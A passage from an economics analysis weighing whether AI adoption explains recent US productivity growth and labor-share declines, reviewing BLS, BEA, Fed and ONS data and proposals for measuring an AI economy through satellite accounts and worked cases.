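American output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the decade before the pandemic. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures from November 2026 show these percentage changes for nonfarm business:

| | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour | Hourly pay after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
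| 2024 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

From late 2007 to late 2019, output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so productivity growth has returned to normal rather than become unusually fast.

Growth was stronger in the latest quarter, the third of 2026. BEA estimates that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent and real gross domestic income at 4.4 percent, so the spending and income sides agree. BLS first estimated productivity growth of 3.6 percent for the quarter, using BEA's early figure of 3.4 percent for GDP growth. After BEA raised that figure, BLS raised its productivity estimate to 4.9 percent on 8 December, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). BLS also raised its estimate of productivity growth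 over the year from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. The yearly figure is a better guide because quarterly productivity is volatile.

A pay cut alone (case C) cannot explain these figures, because it would leave output per worker unchanged, whereas output per worker rises in cases A and B. Hourly pay grew faster than consumer prices in every year, but its real gain from 2023 to 2025 was only about half the gain in productivity. The figures fit either a real saving combined with some pressure on pay or an ordinary expansion in which pay was slow to catch up with productivity.

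### How far to trust the hours

Productivity grew in large part because hours worked barely increased, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has revised its estimates of those hours considerably. In March 2026 it lowered them for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2026). Its output estimates did not change, so estimated productivity rose.

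In a similar revision, BLS cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. This persuaded the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that AI's productivity take-off had become visible (Fortune, 2026). In the same article, Torsten Slok, another economist, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation statistics, or in the profit margins of most large companies.

The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes one way the revised count could be too low. Many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report to BLS but omit them from their unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. BLS then uses the insurance reports to revise the headcounts. If the number of omitted workers grew in 2024 and 2025, actual hours grew faster than measured hours, so productivity grew more slowly than it seemed to.

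Measured productivity growth also depends on the starting year. Output per hour jumped early in the pandemic and then fell back. Syverson (2026) thinks this swing was mostly a measurement effect, because the mix of people at work and the use of capacity both changed. Growth looks faster when measured from the 2022 low than from 2019.

### What remains after counting capital

TFP has grown much less than output per hour. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) divides the growth of output per hour in private nonfarm business as follows, in percentage points:

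| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| More capital per hour of work | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| More skilled or experienced workers | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Output per hour | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The parts do not add up exactly to the totals because of rounding, and the totals predate the November revisions. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.6 percent in 2023, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, and half as fast in 2025, while the use of AI was spreading. TFP growth still averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6 percent in the previous business cycle.

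The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (TFP) series also adjusts for workers' effort and how many hours a week equipment runs. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, uses the series to examine early 2023 to mid-2026. Output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022. Additional capital and more intensive use contributed 1.3 points, nearly twice as much as before. Adjusted TFP grew by 0.7 percent a year, up from 0.5 percent. Better technology therefore accounts for about 0.2 points of the one-point pickup, and capital and intensity account for about 0.6.

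This resembles case B, in which more capital replaces labor and TFP hardly moves, except that capital did not grow unusually fast. In case B, it does so when the AI company installs its equipment. BLS found that capital input grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, about the same as in each of the previous four years. Capital per hour rose largely because hours grew slowly.

CSIS explains the slow growth in hours differently. Many firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did, and they have since let the surplus shrink. Growth in labor input was about 1.3 percentage points a year lower through 2025 than from 2013 to 2019, while output growth hardly changed. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers later had the largest slowdowns in hours growth. On this account, these firms, like the clerks' firm that laid off ten people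 it had never needed, made a one-time saving that required no new technology.

Surplus staff is the most persuasive rival to the AI explanation because it predicts which industries slowed their hiring, but it is less persuasive for the whole economy after 2025. CSIS compares the episode with the recovery from the 2009 recession, when firms cut labor faster than output, whereas in the third quarter of 2026 output grew quickly and hours did not fall. One quarter is too little evidence to decide between the explanations, but if rapid output growth continues, surplus staff will explain less and less of it.

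The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* tests for a lasting change in productivity growth with a statistical model, which assumes that growth stays near one level for years before switching to another. The model estimates the probability that the economy is now at the higher level. In May 2026, neither of the two productivity measures tested gave strong evidence of a switch. The signals were similarly mixed at the start of the 1990s boom, however, so this result does not rule out case A appearing later.

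### The labor share since the pandemic

Labor's share of nonfarm business output was at a record low in the third quarter of 2026, by BLS's measure. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, a June 2026 study on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, examines whether the decline since the pandemic differs from earlier ones. At the time, the share was 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level.

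The New York Fed economists aligned past business cycles at the quarter when unemployment was lowest and tracked the labor share from there. Before 2000, the share typically rose during a recession, fell in the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply and never really recovered. The path since 2019 looks more like the older cycles, with a sharp rise, a modest fall and then a flat stretch. If the resemblance holds, the share should rise again as the expansion goes on, but it had not done so by the third quarter.

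They also asked whether output had moved toward industries that pay out less of their income to workers. Using 14 broad sectors, they divided the change in the payroll share, which leaves out employer-paid benefits, into two parts:

change in payroll share = changes within sectors + effect of output moving between sectors.

The fall from 2019 to 2024 came entirely from changes within sectors. Output moved between sectors at the start of the pandemic, but most of that movement soon reversed.

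This is mild evidence against case A or B occurring on a large scale, at least where firms buy AI as a service. In case A, income moves from a firm that pays 37.5 percent of its value added to staff to an AI company that pays 10 percent. If the two companies are in different sectors, about 8 of the 28 points that labor loses come from output moving between sectors. If they are in the same sector, or if the firm owns its AI, the whole loss counts as a change within sectors, as it does in case C. A shift in sales from ordinary firms to highly profitable ones in the same sector would also count as a change within sectors.

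The New York Fed economists conclude that the fall follows the same pattern as earlier ones. That is a fair reading of their data, but their comparison of sectors ends in 2024, when few firms used AI much, so it provides little evidence about what caused the record lows of 2026.

The data on profits are more recent. Corporate profits, which BEA measures after depreciation, rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $206 billion in the third. These increases fit case A or C better than case B, where nearly all the income workers lose goes to pay for equipment. But profits also rise when prices rise faster than wages or when sales surge, and these figures include the normal return on capital as well as pure profit.

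### Two BEA studies of industries that use AI

Two BEA working papers look for AI in the accounts of individual industries. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, use Census Bureau surveys to rank 19 sectors by the percentage of companies that use AI. They count a company as using AI if it reports any use, even a test, and count "don't know" answers as no use. The top quarter of sectors in 2022 were information, real estate and rental, professional services, company management, and education.

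They then compare growth in 2022 and 2023 with growth since 1998, using 61 industries within these sectors:

estimated effect = change in AI-heavy industries − change in other industries.

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, apply the same method to costs and prices. Both papers repeat the main calculations with the sectors that used AI most in 2018, which replaces education with finance. The effects below are in percentage points a year, and an asterisk marks those that chance could easily explain:

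| Effect in AI-heavy industries | Heaviest users in 2022 | Heaviest users in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | +2.1 | +0.9* |
| Growth in output per hour | +1.3 | +0.6* |
| Labor's contribution to output growth | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Purchased inputs' contribution to output growth | −1.6 | −1.0* |
| Growth in output prices | −2.3 | −2.4 |
| Labor costs' contribution to price growth | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| Change in labor's share of output | −1.1 | not reported |
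| Change in capital's share of output | +0.8 | not reported |

The effect on output per hour is statistically weak even in the first column. Labor's lower contribution and slower price growth are the findings most robust to the change of definition.

Taken at face value, the first column fits case A, with AI-heavy industries passing much of the saving on to customers. These industries need less labor and fewer purchased inputs, their TFP rises, and their prices grow more slowly. In case B, TFP would barely have changed.

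The second column allows a less favorable reading, even though its price effect is just as large. An industry's price growth equals the growth of its input costs minus its TFP growth. For the 2022 users, higher TFP accounts for 2.1 of the 2.3 points by which price growth slows. For the 2018 users, TFP accounts for only 0.9 of the 2.4 points, and slower growth in labor costs contributes 1.5. That is closer to case C, with customers receiving much of what workers lose. Slower price growth in AI-heavy industries is therefore not enough to show that AI saved resources there.

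Both readings also depend on the other industries. TFP growth rose from 0.7 percent a year to 2.0 percent in the AI-heavy industries. It fell from 0.5 percent to −0.4 percent elsewhere, which accounts for 0.9 points of the estimated effect on TFP growth. Output per hour in the AI-heavy industries grew by 2.9 percent a year before 2022 and 3.0 percent afterward, so nearly all of the 1.3-point effect on output-per-hour growth comes from a slowdown in the other industries.

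The same is true of labor. Its contribution to growth rose slightly in AI-heavy industries, from 0.7 to 0.9 points, and much more in other industries, from 0.1 to 0.9 points. Restaurants and transport companies were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, and their hiring could make offices appear to be saving labor by comparison. Prices also rose faster in both groups, and inflation was higher outside the AI-heavy group.

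The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, and on average 5.2 percent of companies reported using AI in 2022 and 4.4 percent in 2023. Even if AI users produced a fifth of the output in AI-heavy industries, their TFP would have needed to grow more than 10 percentage points a year faster to raise the whole group's growth by 2.1 points.

Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary and do not claim that AI caused them. They find it "a bit of a puzzle" that AI-heavy industries relied less on computers and other information technology than the comparison would predict. Their method also does not separate companies that make AI from those that use it, so success in selling AI could be mistaken for success in using it.

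### Other comparisons between industries

Most studies with later data find weaker links between AI and productivity. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller 2026), a Kansas City Fed paper, finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that adopted more AI. But adoption explains little of the rise in productivity growth since late 2022, and most of the gains come from a small set of industries. Industries that produce nearly two-thirds of the economy's value added made no net contribution as a group.

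A July note by Federal Reserve economists groups industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in information, finance and business services than in industries with less exposure, such as construction and hotels, but the gap has stayed fairly steady. If AI were behind the faster growth, the gap should have widened. CSIS tried six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and none predicted where productivity accelerated through 2024 or where firms slowed their hiring.

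These results are evidence against a large effect from either kind of automation (case A or case B), since both would raise output per hour where firms use AI. They do not rule out smaller effects, because exposure measures what AI could do in an industry rather than what it does there, and averages across broad industries can hide gains at a few firms.

In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues also find that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Productivity grew by 3.2 percent in 2024, before AI use was widespread, which supports their conclusion. But they finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the strong third quarter. They expect larger effects in the coming years.

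Some researchers, including Bontadini and colleagues, already see a larger effect. Makridis, an economist at Arizona State University, reports that his work with BEA co-authors on actual AI use found benefits for GDP and employment similar to those in his research on exposed occupations. The gains were concentrated in states with more efficient labor markets. If these findings hold up, they fit either the variant of case A in which displaced clerks find other work or an economy in which AI displaces few people.

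It is hard to tell from such comparisons whether AI use leads to growth or growth leads to AI use. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a BEA paper, relates workers' and employers' reports of AI use in 2025 and early 2026 to employment, earnings and output from 2016 to 2024. The paper adjusts for differences between industries and places, but the growth it measures came before the reported AI use. Industries that were already doing well in a state may have had more money to spend on AI, or more reason to try it.

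Executives also report gains. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives for the Atlanta and Richmond Feds, which found that AI use was common but shallow. The measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived, and seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. The three cases don't describe that outcome well because they all hold output at 1,000.

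### Jobs

Employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026, Reuters reports, and cut jobs in November. If AI were replacing workers, one would expect hiring this weak during rapid GDP growth, but unemployment would normally rise too, as it does in cases A and B when the 48 displaced clerks stay idle. The US unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in July and had stayed close to that level since late 2024. Li concludes that the supply of and demand for workers slowed together. A smaller supply of workers would hold down job growth even if no employer used AI.

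The total could still hide losses for some groups. Carollo and colleagues find evidence that AI has affected people early in their careers and those in a few narrow occupations. The Federal Reserve economists describe research finding that firms using AI hired fewer young workers rather than laying people off. This drop in hiring would not show up in layoff figures, and young people who stopped looking for work would not count as unemployed.

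Highfill and Samuels found that in AI-heavy industries in 2022 and 2023, employment of workers under 25 rose relative to that of workers aged 25 to 44, while the younger workers' relative hourly pay fell. AI might have let beginners do work that used to require experience, at lower pay. That would combine a resource saving with labor-cost arbitrage. Neither result is statistically significant when AI-heavy industries are defined as the heaviest AI users in 2018. The data also end before AI agents could take on much work, so they do not contradict later evidence of weaker hiring.

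### Building data centers and using AI

An AI boom can raise GDP and productivity before any firm has saved resources by using AI. Suppose that in the clerks' economy, before anyone adopts AI, a company orders a data center for 100. Domestic builders run their existing equipment longer and hire five people who were out of work. GDP rises from 1,000 to 1,100 and employment from 100 to 105, so output per worker rises from 10 to about 10.5. This gain may disappear when construction stops.

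Li's figures allow for a large effect of this kind, because most of the productivity pickup in them comes from additional capital and more intensive use of capacity. They do not show how much of either came from data centers. Adjusting TFP for intensity of use should remove a temporary gain like the builders', which is a reason to prefer adjusted TFP to output per hour during an investment boom.

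Once data centers are running, they employ few people, and most of the rent they earn is surplus. A country with more of them will therefore tend to have higher output per hour and a lower labor share, even if the firms that rent the computing save hardly anything, as in case B.

Estimates of how much construction has added to GDP vary widely. The Richmond Fed attributes nearly 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 20 percent that Carpinelli and colleagues found for the first nine months of the year after subtracting imports. Neither percentage measures resource saving, because building a data center adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone ever uses it.

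Construction has also raised some prices. Carollo and colleagues found large increases for memory chips and other equipment that data centers need, enough to add to overall inflation. Software prices rose too, perhaps partly because sellers had added AI features. The BEA studies found slower price growth in industries that used AI heavily, so the two effects may push the general price level in opposite directions. The inflation rate alone would therefore not reliably show whether AI was saving resources.

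A cleaner test looks at industries that use AI but do not build it. Li compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution from 2006 to 2019. Finance and education, which are among the heaviest users, did not contribute more than before, and neither did information, which includes both makers and users of AI. Professional services increased its contribution more than any other industry. That may be an early sign of case A among lawyers, consultants and engineers. But the sector also employs many of the country's programmers, and some of its gain may come from building software for the boom.

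## Building a separate account for AI

Most comparisons between industries use broad groups such as professional services, which mix firms that make AI, firms that use it and firms that do neither. British and American statisticians are working on accounts that would separate AI from these groups.

A satellite account is a set of statistics that is separate from the main national accounts but uses compatible definitions, so it does not change GDP. Some satellite accounts add activity that GDP leaves out, such as unpaid housework. A thematic account, the type proposed for AI, only regroups what the main accounts already include. For example, the main accounts do not treat tourism as an industry, so a tourism account brings together the parts of the hotel, airline and restaurant industries that serve tourists.

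*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak 2025) describes how BEA could build a separate account for AI. BEA already has such accounts for other parts of the economy, and estimates that the marine economy made up 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0 percent. These percentages cannot be added together, because the same product can appear in several accounts. Software, for example, would count in both the digital economy and the AI economy.

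### Finding AI inside broader categories

BEA starts such an account from its supply and use tables, which show what each industry makes and who buys it. Statisticians choose the products relevant to the account's theme, estimate what part of each belongs to it, and trace that part to the industries that produce it. The finished account shows the theme's output, contribution to GDP, employment and pay.

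The choice of products depends on the definition of AI. The Census Bureau's definition includes data analytics and image processing, which companies used long before chatbots. Highfill and colleagues suggest starting with chips, software, computer and data services, and research, and say one could argue for including data center construction. Small changes in survey wording can also greatly affect measured AI use. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services and asked instead about any business function. According to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a proposal from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, the share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent.

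Estimating the AI part is harder because the American tables have no category for AI, although they are detailed enough to list three kinds of powered circular saw blade. Official trade data combine AI chips with other chips, so Highfill and colleagues suggest using the financial reports of companies such as Nvidia or buying private data. A government survey found that 2,590 companies spent money on AI research in 2019, but later surveys have not consistently included the question.

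For software, statisticians could estimate AI's share of an industry's sales from the share of pay that goes to occupations such as data scientists. This method could badly understate the sales of AI companies that employ few people. Suppose the AI company in case A, with sales of 200 and a payroll of 20, belongs to the same industry as ordinary software publishers with sales of 300 and a payroll of 180. AI staff earn a tenth of the industry's pay, so this method would assign AI a tenth of the industry's sales, or 50 instead of 200.

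The account must also avoid counting a service twice. In one of BEA's examples, a software company pays $25 for an AI code generator and uses it to write a program that it sells for $100. Sales total $125, but GDP rises by only $100, because the program's price already includes the cost of the code generator. Sales figures also leave out AI that firms make for their own use, which the accounts record as investment.

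### The British plan

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) set out its approach on 21 September 2026 in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. It has chosen several product categories relevant to AI and will keep the account consistent with the main national accounts. ONS intends the account as a possible framework for tracking the production and use of AI, as well as investment in it.

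The ONS acknowledges difficulties with concepts, definitions, data, residence and economic ownership. Residence determines which country's accounts include a producer. For example, a British firm might pay an Irish company for a model that the Irish company's American parent trained and now runs on servers in Norway. The accounts assign an asset to its economic owner, the party that bears its risks and receives its benefits, which may not be the legal owner. If the American parent held the copyright but a British subsidiary paid for the training and kept the revenue, there would be a good case for counting the model as British investment.

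A related problem already affects British figures on digital infrastructure. If a property company owns a data center, the ONS classes the company under real estate and leaves its spending out of these figures, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*. The figures also exclude cooling systems and server racks.

Britain has an estimate based on a list of companies, the UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), which counts more than 5,800 AI companies with revenue of £23.9 billion and value added of £11.8 billion. Such a list is quicker to compile than an account, but it probably misses most of the AI that banks and retailers build for themselves. The list also cannot explain changes in GDP. EconoTimes' *UK GDP Growth Reaches 0.7% as Computer Programming Output Rises* (2026) reports that when computer programming output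 grew by 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, ONS could not say how much of companies' turnover came from AI and cloud computing.

### BEA's promised figures

BEA's director promised in June to release "groundbreaking experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy" within the year (Arora 2026). BEA does not appear to have published them by early December.

The work covers production, including data center construction, algorithm development and energy use. According to Carollo and colleagues, companies that make AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, so there should be plenty to measure. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, also urge agencies to start AI accounts now, and their "AI GDP" is an early attempt at one.

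Regular figures may still be slow to appear. BEA's *Digital Economy* page lists estimates for 2017 to 2022 that came out in December 2023, almost a year after the period ended. A year is long enough for most AI companies to replace their leading models.

### Two proposals for measuring use

An account of production contains little information about the firms that buy AI. Brookings proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index to fill this gap quickly. AI companies already count the tokens their models process. They would convert these counts, and usage of image generators and other models, into a common unit and report them by customers' industry and region, without naming customers. A government standards agency would set the rules for measurement and privacy.

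Brookings argues that if productivity and AI use jump together in an industry, the gain probably comes from technology, not from firms cutting staff in a slump. That may be right, but the joint jump doesn't show that the technology saves resources. Output per worker rises by 92 percent in both case A and case B, and token counts could be identical because the AI service does the same work in each.

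In the longer term, Brookings wants the accounts to separate AI equipment from other investment and to show each industry's purchases of AI services. It also wants surveys of which tasks people do with AI, and better accounts of unpaid work at home. Current household accounts value housework by the hours people spend on it, so if a machine did the cleaning, the measured value of housework would fall.

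Goldschlag starts from surveys and payroll records that the government already has. The most useful may be the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on millions of unemployment insurance records and appear about three quarters after the period they cover. They show employment, earnings, hiring and departures by industry, and Goldschlag wants to add occupations. The Census Bureau could then link the records to surveys of firms' AI use to see whether firms that use AI employ fewer clerks or pay them less.

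However, earnings records without hours would not distinguish shorter hours from lower hourly pay. If all eight of the tax firm's employees stayed, their quarterly earnings would be the same whether they worked 25 percent fewer hours or accepted 25 percent less per hour.

Goldschlag also suggests asking employers how many people they hired or lost because of AI, but warns that the answers will become less reliable as AI gets harder to separate from other changes. Even accurate answers would not distinguish case A from case B, since both firms would report 50 lost jobs.

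Goldschlag's plan is better for finding pay cuts, and Brookings' is better for tracking AI spending. Both plans would have statistical agencies get data from AI companies. Goldschlag would match the names of business customers to government records under strict privacy rules. This matching would allow much more detailed research than Brookings' anonymous totals.

### What an AI account would show in the three cases

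An account built the way BEA describes would show the AI company's sales and pay, and the difference between them as surplus. It would not show the cost of the company's capital or the economy's resource saving, so the table adds both. The table also includes the variant of case B in which the AI company sells its service at a loss, for 200.

| | Case A | Case B | Case B, sold at a loss | Case C |
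|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's sales | 200 | 295 | 200 | 0 |
| Compensation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gross operating surplus | 180 | 275 | 180 | 0 |
| Not shown: depreciation and normal return | 160 | 270 | 270 | 0 |
| Not shown: resource saving | 120 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The AI economy looks almost 50% larger in case B than in case A, although AI saves only a twelfth as many resources. When the service in case B sells at a loss, the two accounts are identical. A large or fast-growing AI economy is therefore not evidence that AI saves resources.

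In case C the account is empty, so statisticians would have to look elsewhere for the pay cut. An AI account could even be misleading. In the earlier variant where the service replaced 30 clerks and the firm used the threat of automation to cut everyone else's pay, the AI company's figures are the same as in case A, but the economy saves nothing.

Highfill and colleagues note that productivity gains from the code generator should appear in the operating surplus of the software company that buys it, but cannot be identified there. A pay cut, for example, would also raise that surplus.

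### The data that would separate the cases

In the worked example, the cost of capital and hours valued at the old pay rates are enough to calculate the resource saving, which distinguishes the three cases. They also show that the variant with 30 replaced clerks and a pay cut saves no resources, because the labor saved and the added capital are both worth 160.

A real economy needs three more kinds of data, because AI companies serve many industries, output changes, and suppliers may be foreign:

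| Data | Who could collect it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI purchases by industry | Census Bureau; AI companies | AI often comes inside other software |
| Hours and pay by task | BLS; state governments | Payroll records rarely describe tasks |
| Capital services and their cost | BEA and BLS | Industry figures mix AI equipment with other capital |
| Prices for comparable work | BLS | Someone must check that the quality is equal |
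| Ownership of AI companies and assets | BEA | Companies can move assets abroad by contract |

Purchases of AI link an AI company's costs to the firms where hours worked have fallen. The Census Bureau planned to ask about AI expenses in its main annual business survey for 2025, but by mid-2026 it had published only the 2023 results. Spending data would improve on the comparisons by Highfill and Samuels, who had to rank industries by the percentage of companies using AI. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), already covers firms' AI spending and its effect on their operating costs. Neither survey can measure the cost of providing the AI.

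Hours by task are probably the hardest to collect. A clerk may keep the same job title while AI takes over half of the work and the employer fills the time with other tasks. Washington state already requires employers to report occupations in their unemployment insurance records. Getting other states to do so in a standard form would be hard, and occupations are still broader than tasks. BLS could ask a sample of workers how they spend their hours, with and without AI. Goldschlag suggests adding questions about tasks to the monthly household survey, though its sample is too small for detailed occupations.

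Measuring capital costs would add the most to an AI account for the least effort. BEA and BLS already estimate capital services by industry, but the account they published in April 2026 ends in 2024 and does not show AI equipment separately. A few large companies own much of that equipment, so statisticians could get much of the missing data from a short survey of what those companies paid for their chips, how heavily they use them and when they retire them. Their financial reports are a weaker substitute, because companies choose how many years to spread the cost over. Statisticians would still have to estimate the return investors require.

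Statisticians need prices to tell whether output has stayed the same. For AI that replaces people, BLS would need experts to judge samples of the AI's work and of the human work it replaced. Statistical agencies could also buy price data. BEA already uses a private firm's prices for cloud computing.

Ownership matters most when the supplier is abroad. BEA surveys multinational companies and could ask about AI models and data centers separately. That would show which country receives the profit, but finding out which households receive it would still require distributional accounts.

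Highfill and colleagues say that changing government surveys to isolate AI would take many years. Data from private companies will probably come first, but a company can stop supplying them whenever it no longer sees a benefit.
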